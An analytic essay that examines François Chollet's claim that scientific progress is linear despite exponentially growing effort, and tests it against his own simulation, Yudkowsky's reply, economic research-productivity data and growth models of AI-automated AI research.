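# Chollet's argument that science improves itself yet advances only linearly

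## Chollet's argument from the history of science

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher best known for Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and for the ARC tests of abstract reasoning. In essays from 2012 and 2017, he argued against the forecast that an AI able to improve AI would set off a runaway process. He compared such an AI to science, which already improves its own tools and has taken in ever more people and money, yet in his view has progressed at a roughly steady rate. He expected a self-improving AI to progress in the same way.

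The forecast of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow. The term now refers to AI systems designing better AI systems at an accelerating pace. This process depends on recursive self-improvement, in which a system's output makes the system better at producing more output.

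Much of the dispute depends on the difference between linear progress, which adds the same absolute amount in each period, and exponential growth, which adds the same percentage. An intelligence explosion needs at least exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 every decade reaches 200 after a century and 600 after five centuries. If it gains 10% every decade instead, it reaches 259 after a century and more than 11,700 after five.

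### The argument and its reasons

Put together from the two essays and a 2019 interview, the argument runs as follows.

1. Science improves itself. Discoveries lead to computers, instruments and the internet, and these speed up later research.
2. The inputs to science have grown exponentially.
3. The output of science, judged by the importance of what scientists find out, has been roughly linear.
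4. Science is the closest thing in existence to a self-improving AI.
5. So a self-improving AI would probably not explode either.

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) cites estimates of science's inputs: the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Computing power also grew exponentially. For science's output, he relies mostly on his own judgement. He writes that nobody understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that the half-century before 1940 may even have brought more progress. Computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, while algorithms had become only a few times better. He later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data.

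Chollet rejects counts of papers and patents, the usual evidence for exponential progress, because they track how many people work in a field. He still held this view in May 2024, when he predicted that using language models to write a hundred times more low-quality papers would slow science down, in a remark recorded by the programmer Simon Willison (2024).

His main explanation for the gap between effort and progress is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. He writes that nobody in information theory will ever match the 1948 paper that founded the field. In the 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he added several obstacles that grow as a field matures. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. As the number of researchers grows, they spend more of their time keeping up with one another. The remaining experiments need more expensive equipment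 because researchers have already run the cheap ones. And whenever one part of the system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He compared this to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it goes. Air resistance still holds it to a top speed, and without air, another limit would take over. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applied a similar idea to AI in 2026, predicting more loss and repetition as developers put more agents on a problem.

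Some of these reasons would apply to an AI more than others, a distinction Chollet does not make. If the easy discoveries are made first, the remaining ones are harder for any researcher, including an AI. But people need long training because each of them has to learn a field from the beginning, and an AI that can copy what it knows might avoid most of that training.

It is also unclear why progress should be linear, since rising difficulty and rising effort would have to cancel almost exactly, for centuries, across unrelated fields. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet suggested that this is no coincidence, because the scientific community expects steady progress and adjusts its resources to deliver it. When investment and progress fall, he said, easier discoveries are left unmade and somebody steps in to make them, much as in a market. This would explain the linear trend, but it weakens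 the comparison with AI. If linear progress depends partly on how much people choose to spend on research, an AI project with a different pattern of spending could see a different result.

Chollet called this argument his intuition, and said in 2019 that it was "not like a mathematical proof". He said he wanted to question a dominant narrative.

### The 2012 model of discovery

The 2012 essay includes a small mathematical simulation. A new field holds 100 possible discoveries, each with an impact and a required effort, each a separate random number from 0 to 100. Chollet made all values equally likely because he had no data. Researchers arrive one after another. Each has 100 points of effort for a whole career and picks, from the remaining discoveries, the set with the greatest total impact within that limit.

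Averaging the results of 100 runs, Chollet found that the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He called the decline exponential and concluded that science gets exponentially harder.

His figures do not show an exponential decline, in which each term is the same fraction of the one before. The second researcher achieved 39% as much as the first, and the third achieved 79% as much as the second. At a steady 39%, the third would have collected only 120 points.

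Chollet does not work out which curve the model produces, but one can derive a good approximation from his assumptions. A researcher with a limited budget does best, more or less, by taking the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort. Suppose that the researchers so far have taken every discovery whose ratio of impact to effort is above some threshold t, where t is at least 1. At each level of impact v, they have then taken the discoveries that cost less than v/t, and these cost v/2t on average. With 100 discoveries spread evenly over a square of 100 by 100, there are 0.01 per unit of area, so the totals are:

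- effort spent = ∫ 0.01 × (v/t) × (v/2t) dv, for v from 0 to 100, or about 1,667/t²
- impact gained = ∫ 0.01 × (v/t) × v dv, over the same range, or about 3,333/t

Eliminating t, and counting 100 points of effort per researcher, gives

total impact ≈ 816 × √n

where n is the number of researchers so far. The first three researchers should therefore collect 816, 338 and 260 points, close to the 801, 310 and 246 that Chollet reports. A small shortfall is to be expected, since whole discoveries seldom add up to exactly 100 points of effort.

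The formula holds until t falls to 1, by which point about 17 researchers have taken 3,333 of the field's 5,000 points, or two thirds. After that, contributions shrink linearly, and the fiftieth researcher takes the last points.

In the square-root stretch of the model, later researchers make fewer discoveries, and each one takes more work, but the discoveries are just as important on average. The first researcher makes about 12, the second 5 and the third 4, while the average impact stays at about 67. Chollet seems not to have noticed this. He expected latecomers to write as many papers as their predecessors, on narrower and more obscure matters.

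The most important case for Chollet's argument is exponential growth in effort, such as when the number of researchers who have ever worked in the field doubles every decade.

| Researchers so far | Total impact | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 816 | |
| 2 | 1,155 | 338 |
| 4 | 1,633 | 478 |
| 8 | 2,309 | 676 |
| 16 | 3,266 | 957 |
| 32 | 4,514 | 1,248 |
| 50 (pool empty) | 5,000 | 486 |

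Up to 16 researchers, each doubling of effort adds about 41% more impact than the one before, whereas linear progress would mean the same gain every decade. Total impact grows exponentially at half the rate of effort until the field quite suddenly runs out of discoveries. Chollet notes that the number of available discoveries only changes the scale of the graph, so a field with more of them would grow exponentially for longer.

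One problem is that Chollet treats two descriptions of rising difficulty as "strictly equivalent", but they differ, and the simulation matches neither. In the first, each discovery takes a fixed multiple of the effort the previous one took. If that multiple is two, and effort doubles every decade, scientists make one discovery per decade, and progress is linear, as he claims. In the second, each researcher achieves a fixed fraction of what the previous one achieved. If that fraction is 79%, the first ten researchers achieve about 90% of everything the field will ever yield, and no amount of hiring can keep progress steady after that.

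None of this shows that real science progresses exponentially. The square root comes from spreading the discoveries evenly by difficulty, so that very easy ones are as common as hard ones, and a different spread would give a different curve. But the simulation does not support the claim of linear progress, which has to rest on the historical record.

### A self-improving AI in the model

Chollet then imagines an AI that does AI research and rewrites its own code to use whatever it finds. The more it has discovered, the faster it works. But he argues that each discovery has only a fixed fraction of the impact of the one before. He believed his simulation had confirmed this exponential decline.

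The outcome follows from a familiar fact about such series. However many terms one adds to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, the sum never passes 2. In the same way the AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling, which Chollet calls C. Its working speed depends on its total knowledge, so that levels off too. From then on the AI makes ever smaller discoveries at a constant pace. In his notation the rate of progress at the Nth discovery is

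C × K × fₜ / (ΔT × fᵢᴺ)

where K is the impact of the first discovery, ΔT the time it took, fₜ the factor by which knowledge speeds up research, and fᵢ the factor by which impact shrinks from one discovery to the next. Everything here is constant except fᵢᴺ, which keeps growing, so the rate falls towards zero, "like that of a frustrated grad student".

The AI in Chollet's model stagnates because he assumes that the total impact of all possible discoveries is finite. He more or less acknowledges this, saying the result is intuitive to anyone who accepts that there is a limited amount to discover about intelligence. But the model does not fix that amount, and he grants that enough big discoveries could produce exponential progress at the start. If the limit is far above human ability, an AI could go through something very like an intelligence explosion before reaching it.

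Replacing the exponential decline with the square-root curve changes the forecast. The AI's working speed rises in proportion to what it has discovered so far, while the return on each unit of effort falls in the same proportion. These effects cancel, so progress is exactly linear until the AI has taken two thirds of the pool. The simulated field therefore supports Chollet's general conclusion about self-improvement better than his own algebra does, because the progress of an AI with fixed hardware neither explodes nor stagnates, at least for a good while.

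Fixed hardware is a strong assumption, though, and Chollet concedes that with exponentially growing computing resources the AI could make linear progress, or do better if the resources grow fast enough. With the square-root curve, the same resources would produce exponential progress for as long as the pool lasted. Chollet cites fifty years of exponential growth in computing power as one of the inputs to human science, and there is no obvious reason to assume it for human scientists but not for the AI.

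Chollet also considers an objection to both models, that the stock of discoveries is not fixed. The transistor, for example, opened up a new field of research into its uses. He admits that this would invalidate the simple model, and responds by applying the same model to paradigm shifts. He argues that the pool of possible shifts is finite, that researchers devote exponentially growing effort to finding them, and that each shift matters less than the last, so the territory open to science expands only linearly. This reply has the same weakness as the original model. If the pool of paradigm shifts resembles the pool of discoveries in his simulation, exponentially growing effort would open up new territory exponentially until the shifts ran short. Chollet left it to others to gather the data, and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

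### Slow loops and fast ones

In part of his 2017 essay, listed on his website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argues that intelligence cannot grow in a brain cut off from a body, a culture and problems to solve. In the rest, he extends his argument about science to self-improving systems in general. Better manufacturing robots build better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has greater means of conquest, and money makes more money. He says such systems are common and tend to show linear progress, or growth that levels off, because of bottlenecks and counter-reactions.

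Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has argued since the 1990s that an intelligence explosion is possible, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He countered the general claim with the example of world GDP, which has grown exponentially over long periods because people keep finding ways around whatever runs short. This seems decisive against any rule that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. It is weaker evidence against the claim about science, since the world economy has also had growing supplies of labour and capital.

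Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies for getting in their own way and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. If he is right, science is a poor guide to AI, but he offered no evidence for this explanation and said only that it would take a much longer discussion.

Yudkowsky's strongest point is that feedback loops run at enormously different speeds. Chollet is right that the world is full of "recursive self-improvement" if the term covers any process with a positive feedback loop. But in a nuclear weapon, neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons, and the whole cascade is over before a human nerve cell could fire. A bystander who has lived safely alongside slower loops can't infer anything about that one from the experience. Yudkowsky suggested that signals passing between an AI's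 transistors might likewise form a much faster loop than scientists reading one another's papers.

This means we cannot infer that no self-improving system will explode from the fact that science has not. It does not show that AI research would explode, because a loop also needs enough gain in each cycle. The chain reaction in a nuclear power station runs through many cycles a second, yet it holds steady because each atom that splits causes, on average, just one more to split. Chollet's claim is fundamentally about this gain. If each round of discovery makes the next sufficiently harder, a faster loop will reach the hard discoveries sooner but will not cause an explosion.

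Even if Chollet is right that scientific progress is linear, its speed still matters. An AI that produced a century's worth of scientific progress every year would be making linear progress, but few people would find that reassuring.

How much faster the loop could run depends on the bottlenecks. Chollet wrote in 2017 that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky countered with a thought experiment in which AI researchers' brains run a thousand times faster, and they can use computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster instead of 1,000, because the researchers would have to wait for their computations. Both positions are guesses, but Chollet's is harder to defend, since it implies that thinking a thousand times faster would make almost no difference.

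### Chollet's later statements

Chollet has since set out to speed up science himself. In January 2025 he announced Ndea, a new laboratory he had founded with Mike Knoop, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. In Y Combinator's *Ndea*, the company promises artificial general intelligence that will bring "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime" and describes a "factory for rapid scientific advancement". Summify's *François Chollet* reports that he predicts such an AI by about 2030 and aims for systems that improve themselves without humans in the loop, but it is a machine-written summary of a 2026 interview and so a weak source.

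Chollet's tone has changed a great deal since 2012, but his position may not have. He said in 2019 that one can "absolutely accelerate" any problem-solving process, and progress at a faster pace can still be linear. He doesn't say in any of these later statements whether AI-driven science would keep accelerating or settle at a new, faster pace. On the website where he now introduces himself as a co-founder of Ndea, he still sums up the 2012 essay as he always has, saying that resources have grown exponentially while the pace of scientific progress has been linear.

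## Whether scientific progress is linear

Chollet judged scientific progress mostly by his own sense of how much discoveries mattered. Economists have measured something close to scientific progress, and they agree that it takes more and more effort. But much of the progress they measure is exponential, and whether that contradicts Chollet depends largely on the scale used.

### Research effort and research productivity

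The best-known measurements come from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), whose *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* splits growth into two factors:

growth = research productivity × research effort

For a whole economy, growth means the yearly percentage rise in total factor productivity, a measure of technology defined as output per combined unit of labour and capital. Research effort is the effective number of researchers, which the economists estimate as the number that research spending could have hired at the wage of skilled workers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers.

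"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as something that raises technology by a constant percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at 2% a year forever, as many growth models assume.

The American record looks very different. In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall mirrors the rise in effort, and the rest, a factor of less than two, reflects slower growth. The measure of effort is crude, since it leaves out foreign research and includes spending on music, books and films, but the gap is too large for these flaws to explain. With constant research productivity,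 23 times the effort would have raised growth from 2% to 46%.

National totals could still be misleading. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, and if the extra researchers simply spread out across them, research on each product could be as productive as ever. To check this, the economists also looked at individual technologies. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regularity that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of around 35% a year. Keeping this up took over 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Other ways of measuring the industry's output and research give declines of between 5-fold and 26-fold, according to figures from the published article in slides by Bui (2025), also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

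Crops and drugs mostly follow the same pattern. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seed rose 23-fold and the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. Cotton is an exception, as its research productivity rose slightly when research on crop protection is included. For new drugs, the published article, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020), reports a 9-fold rise in research effort and a 5-fold fall in productivity by 2014, with some recovery after 2007. Among 469 listed companies, research productivity fell about 9-fold over three decades.

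### The difficulty exponent

To describe how quickly research gets harder, Bloom and colleagues use a difficulty exponent, β. They assume that research productivity is proportional to A to the power −β, where A is the level of technology. Writing S for research effort, this gives

growth of A = constant × S × A^(−β)

Suppose A grows at a steady percentage rate. The factor A^(−β) then shrinks β times as fast as A grows, and S has to grow at that same rate to make up for it. Therefore

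growth rate of A = growth rate of S / β

For chips, β is about 0.2. Effort grew by 6.8% a year, and 6.8 / 0.2 gives growth of 34%, close to the actual 35%. For the US economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports the published estimate of β as 3.1. Dividing effort growth of 4.3% a year by 3.1 gives about 1.4%, compared with actual growth of about 1.5%. The earlier working-paper estimate of 3.4 gives 1.3%.

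The close match is not independent evidence for the formula, because the economists calculated β from the same data. For chips, they divided the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by the 35% growth in density. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) warns that this method is unreliable when the data are noisy, though it works well in the cases where Bloom and colleagues used it. The economists also assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. When they allowed for some duplication of work, the economy's research productivity still fell by 4.1% a year.

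Each time technology doubles, the number of researchers must be multiplied by 2 to the power β to maintain the same percentage growth. That means about 15% more researchers for chips, and between eight and nine times as many for the economy. So chip research has unusually mild diminishing returns, and its research productivity has fallen faster than the economy's because chips have gone through many more doublings.

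The square-root curve in Chollet's 2012 simulation fits the same formula, with a β of 2.

### Steps or percentages

Bloom and colleagues describe exponential inputs producing exponential output, whereas Chollet claims that such inputs produce linear output. People often cite the economists in support of Chollet, but the two claims agree only if one measures progress on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as an equal step.

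The table below illustrates the difference using chip density. It assumes that density doubled every two years and that the number of researchers grew by a steady 6.8%.

| Year | Researchers (1971 = 1) | Chip density (1971 = 1) | Doublings since 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1981 | 2.0 | 32 | 5 |
| 1991 | 3.9 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 2001 | 7.7 | 32,768 | 15 |
| 2011 | 15.2 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

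The number of researchers roughly doubled every decade. Transistor counts grew exponentially, doubling five times per decade. If each doubling counts as one unit of progress, that growth is linear, which matches Chollet's pattern of exponential effort and linear progress.

If this is the kind of linear progress Chollet has in mind, it does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. An AI whose abilities doubled every two years would progress linearly on a logarithmic scale, and after twenty years it would be about a thousand times as capable. The pace would accelerate only if the doublings came closer together, which didn't happen with chips. But even a constant rate of doubling is far from the modest, steady progress his argument suggests.

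Bloom and colleagues don't claim that their scale is the only correct one. In the working paper, they call their definition of ideas convenient and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark at all. He added that innovations naturally do less for people's well-being as people get richer.

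For chips, it matters a lot whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. From 1971 to 2014, transistor density rose about three-million-fold, and so did the number of transistors added each year. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each one was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. It seems odd to call this a collapse in productivity, although each researcher's contribution in percentage terms did fall 18-fold.

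For the US economy, it matters much less whether we measure absolute or percentage gains, because research became much less productive on either scale. Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.5% a year and roughly tripled over the period, while its percentage growth rate fell by a factor of about 1.8. The absolute gain each year was therefore about 1.7 times as large at the end as at the start, but research effort was 23 times as large.

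For medicine, the economists used an absolute scale from the start, measuring output in years of life saved, because life expectancy rises by a fairly stable number of years per decade. Research productivity fell about 5-fold for cancer as a whole and 25-fold for heart disease when they counted clinical trials as the research input, but it barely fell for cancer when they counted publications. Medicine is probably the best support for Chollet in this work, because its output is close to linear without any change of scale and people care about that output directly.

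### Growth by addition

Other economists argue that technology as a whole has been growing linearly all along. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US total factor productivity from 1947 to 1983, then used each to predict the years up to 2019. The straight line did far better. With productivity in 1947 set at 1, the increase has been about 0.0245 a year since, with no obvious change over time. This was about 2.5% growth at first, but the same increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total, so the growth rate had halved after about 40 years. On this account, progress has been steady and linear, and many economists call it a productivity slowdown because they expect exponential growth.

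Philippon found the same pattern abroad. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's errors in forecasting ten years ahead were 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon formally compared the two models on US data from 1890 to 2022, allowing the trend in each to change over time. Until about 1960, the data did not clearly favour either model. By 2022, the linear model had a probability close to 1, even for someone who began by strongly favouring the exponential. They concede that a curve bending upwards more gently than an exponential could still fit.

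This is good evidence for Chollet, at least over the past 90 years. Combined with a large rise in research effort, it fits the pattern he described without the use of a logarithmic scale. It also weakens Yudkowsky's main counterexample, that world GDP has grown exponentially over long periods. As technology improves, it becomes profitable to give each worker more equipment. Better technology and more equipment both raise output per worker, so its yearly gains keep getting larger even when technology improves in equal steps. An upward curve in GDP therefore does not by itself show that technology is growing exponentially.

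The evidence supports Chollet less well over longer periods. Jones and colleagues estimate that, with productivity in 1890 set at 1, productivity rose by about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year by 1950. Philippon links the change to the widespread use of electricity, and finds two earlier breaks in British GDP per person, one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. Over four centuries, progress looks like a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last. Chollet's figures for the growth of science go back to 1500, but Philippon did not find linear progress over that whole period. If AI proved as important a technology as electricity, Philippon's model would allow for another, steeper line.

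Some people dispute the linear fit itself. A participant in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique that concluded that exponentials fit longer trends better in a fair comparison, and that the linear model's advantage in recent data comes mostly from assumptions about random errors. The 2026 comparison partly addresses this critique because it uses data going back to 1890 and tests several versions of each model. Even so, linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a few decades when growth is slow.

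Total factor productivity is not a measure of science, which is a bigger problem for both sides. It also depends on how well businesses use existing technology, and it can miss discoveries that never reach the market.

### Scientists' own judgement

Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen came closer to measuring what Chollet meant by progress. For the 2018 article that Chollet cites, they showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields and asked which was more important. Sorting the answers by decade of discovery gives a rough history of how important each period's best work was.

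In physics, the scientists rated discoveries from the 1910s to 1930s highest and later ones lower. Ratings in chemistry and medicine showed no such decline. Chollet overstates the result when he describes it as flat in every field, but in none of the three did ratings rise nearly as much as scientific effort did over the same period.

The survey has the advantage that scientists judge importance directly, but their preferences don't show how much more important one discovery is than another. The survey also doesn't measure how many important discoveries each decade produced, because it compares only prize-winning work and the number of prizes is limited. If a later decade had produced ten times as many discoveries of the same quality, the ratings could look the same. Opinions about importance also take time to form, and the education of today's physicists was built on the quantum mechanics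 of the 1920s.

### Whether ideas are really harder to find

Two recent studies accept that research spending has outpaced productivity growth but question whether this is because ideas have become harder to find. The first, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), separates turning research into ideas from turning ideas into growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. The economists used patents to represent ideas and followed US firms from 1977 to 2021.

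Economists found that patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% tended to get about 2.6% more patents, and by 2016 about 4.8% more. These are correlations, so the extra spending may not have caused the extra patents. Firms with more patents also grew faster, and this link did not weaken. Other factors common to all firms held back growth, especially after 2002. The economists suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas.

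Chollet would probably object to using patents, since he thinks such counts mainly track how many people work in a field. Growth in the field explains a rise in total patents better than a rise in patents per dollar. Lower standards could explain the rise per dollar, but Fort and colleagues found similar increases in heavily cited and "breakthrough" patents. The more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that many ideas are never patented, and those may be the ones getting harder to find.

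They also object that the formula will fit any data if β can differ for each industry and period. In the 2017 working paper, β ranges from 0.2 for chips to 7.2 for one measure of corn, and is even negative for one measure of cotton. This makes it risky to treat β as a universal constant and apply it to a new field such as AI, though it doesn't undermine the finding that research productivity fell.

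The second study, *The Rising Returns to R&D* by Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), covers US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The economists point out that if research productivity at private firms were really falling by 8% to 10% a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research spending, but they have increased it. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. They also find that innovations become obsolete faster because rivals replace them sooner.

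These results are easier to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' findings than the study's subtitle, "Ideas are not getting harder to find", suggests. A company can earn a high return by taking a rival's customers with a slightly better product, while adding little to the economy as a whole. Research can therefore become more profitable for each firm even as the economy needs more of it to keep growing.

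If Fort and colleagues are right, adding AI researchers might do less for economic growth than many people hope. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that a large supply of new researchers is the right remedy only if research is the bottleneck. But this is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion than to an economic boom, because an AI company can use a better training method in its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

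The philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue more directly against an intelligence explosion. He reasons that if good ideas get harder to find, a self-improving AI should face the same difficulty, and we should not expect its growth to keep accelerating. The evidence supports the first part of this argument fairly well. A fixed number of researchers usually achieves a smaller percentage gain each year, and nobody has shown that AI research is exempt.

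Whether growth would stop accelerating also depends on how fast research effort grows. In the data on chips and the US economy, effort grew by 4% to 7% a year as employers paid for more research. Progress in AI could itself add to the supply of researchers, and historical growth rates for human research are a poor guide to how quickly that would happen.

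## Why AI researchers might scale where human scientists did not

The main reply to Chollet is that discoveries give scientists better tools but do not produce more scientists. The number of scientists depends on population, training and research budgets, which discoveries change slowly, if at all. An AI researcher is software, so its owner can speed it up and can run more copies as the supply of chips grows. Better software also lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones. AI research could therefore enlarge its own workforce, which human science can hardly do.

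Humanity once had a slow version of this loop. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), drawing on a 2021 report by Davidson, describes it as more ideas leading to more people, who then have more ideas. For most of history, better farming fed larger populations. In Davidson's new loop, AI systems take the place of the people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more generally that standard models of research-driven growth tend to produce explosive growth once an economy can add to its labour by reinvesting output, as it already does with machines.

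### Copies, speed and communication

*Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, by Flo Crivello, gave an early version of this reply to Chollet's 2017 essay, though Crivello admitted that AI was outside his expertise. Some observers had called AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol unfair because the winning program drew about a megawatt of power, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. Crivello asked how 50,000 people, whose brains would use the same megawatt, would have done against it. The closest test he could find was an online experiment in which 1.2 million people jointly played a Pokémon game. They took 394 hours to finish, while a single child needs about 25. With a capable AI, he argued, we could "flip a switch, and get a million more of it", which nobody can do with a brilliant person.

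The Pokémon example suggests that adding players can make things worse, and a million AI researchers would be of little use if they worked together like that crowd. Yudkowsky had a reason to expect better of AIs. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters. He blames their loss on the low bandwidth of human speech. AIs could pass one another far more information, and a new copy would need no training.

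Speed helps in a different way, because one researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't need to coordinate with nine others. Yudkowsky guessed that speeding up researchers' thought a thousandfold might make AI progress 50 times faster. He expected at most a fivefold gain from giving them computers a thousand times as fast. If so, slow thinking limits AI research more than slow computers do, but he had no data for either number.

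Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They add that even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, this workforce would then grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. At the 4.3% annual growth that Bloom and colleagues measured in US research effort, a 100-fold increase would take more than a century.

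### When progress accelerates

A growing workforce is not enough for an explosion, because the problems also get harder. The formula from Bloom and colleagues can show which effect is larger if it includes a parallel-work exponent, λ. This exponent is the percentage rise in the rate of progress from 1% more research effort at one time. It is usually below 1, because some researchers duplicate or hinder each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort speeds up progress by 62%.

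Let A be the level of AI software and C the amount of compute, meaning the computing power available for running AI systems and experiments. If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of each chip, then research effort is C × A. Putting this into the formula, with β again as the difficulty exponent, gives

growth rate of A = constant × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = constant × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

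With compute fixed, each improvement in A adds researchers, which raises growth through λ, and uses up easier discoveries, which lowers growth through β. The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays at a steady percentage if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of A takes a year. The table shows how many years a given number of doublings would take at three levels of difficulty.

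| Doublings of A | β = 1 (r = 0.7) | β = 0.7 (r = 1) | β = 0.5 (r = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 273 | 20 | 7.2 |

When β is 1, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before (2 to the power 0.3). When β is 0.5, each takes about 0.87 times as long (2 to the power −0.2). If the first doubling then takes a year, the total time is 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … years, which adds up to about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates also rise without bound, but nothing becomes infinite at any particular date. No real software will become infinitely good, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it ran into some limit that the formula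 leaves out.

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After five doublings, the slowest has taken only twice as long as the fastest, but after twenty it has taken almost 40 times as long.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same three outcomes from a more general model that does not assume 1% better software always adds 1% to research effort. If it adds only 0.5%, growth accelerates only if r exceeds 2. So fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion, contrary to what Good wrote in 1965.

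Growing compute changes the outcome when r is below 1. Growth in A then no longer fades to nothing but settles at the rate where new chips exactly make up for rising difficulty:

growth rate of A = λ/(β − λ) × growth rate of C

With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, compute growth of 10% a year would sustain software growth of about 23% a year. If software did not add to the workforce, the same compute growth would sustain only 7%. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion in this model, but the feedback loop can still make progress several times faster.

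### How hard is hard enough?

In Chollet's 2012 simulation, β is 2, and λ is 1 because the simulated researchers never duplicate each other's work, so r is one half. With that value, the formula again gives exactly linear progress for an AI with fixed hardware, even though it lets the number of AI researchers grow as their software improves. In a field as hard as the simulated one, Chollet is right that self-improvement does not lead to an explosion, and the main reply to him fails.

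But progress is exactly linear only if β equals 1 + λ, and the argument about easy discoveries gives no reason to expect that value. If β is lower but still above λ, the absolute gains get larger every year while the percentage growth rate falls. If β is below λ, progress explodes. Discoveries get harder to make in all of these cases, so the dispute depends on how fast they get harder. Neither "Ideas are getting harder to find" nor Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns is enough to settle it.

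In human research, r has been both above and below 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The figures from Bloom and colleagues give an r of about 5 for chips and about a third for the US economy. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the doublings would have come faster and faster. Growth in the whole economy would still have faded if every doubling of its productivity had doubled the number of researchers.

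Estimates of β from human science may also be too high for AI researchers, because they combine the effects of two problems: the growing burden of training, which AI could escape, and the shortage of easy discoveries, which it could not. Aghion and colleagues compare the first problem to the fishermen and the second to the pond, since better fishermen do not add fish to the pond.

On the other hand, λ could be lower for AI. A million copies of one model may tend to produce the same idea at the same time, and fast communication would not prevent much of this duplication.

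### Bottlenecks

All of this treats research as if it were only thinking. Chollet's best answer to the reply is probably the point he made on the Lex Fridman Podcast about shifting bottlenecks. In AI research, an obvious candidate for a bottleneck is the compute needed for experiments. Human AI researchers have had exponentially more of it over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. We therefore can't infer from past progress in AI how well researchers would do with a fixed amount of compute.

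Suppose a laboratory's researchers design 10 experiments a week and its computers can run 12. If the laboratory doubles its researchers, they design 20 experiments, but the computers run only 12, so progress rises by 20%. A hundred times as many researchers would achieve no more than that, because the computers still couldn't run the extra experiments. At that point λ has fallen to zero, and so has r, however easy the remaining discoveries may be.

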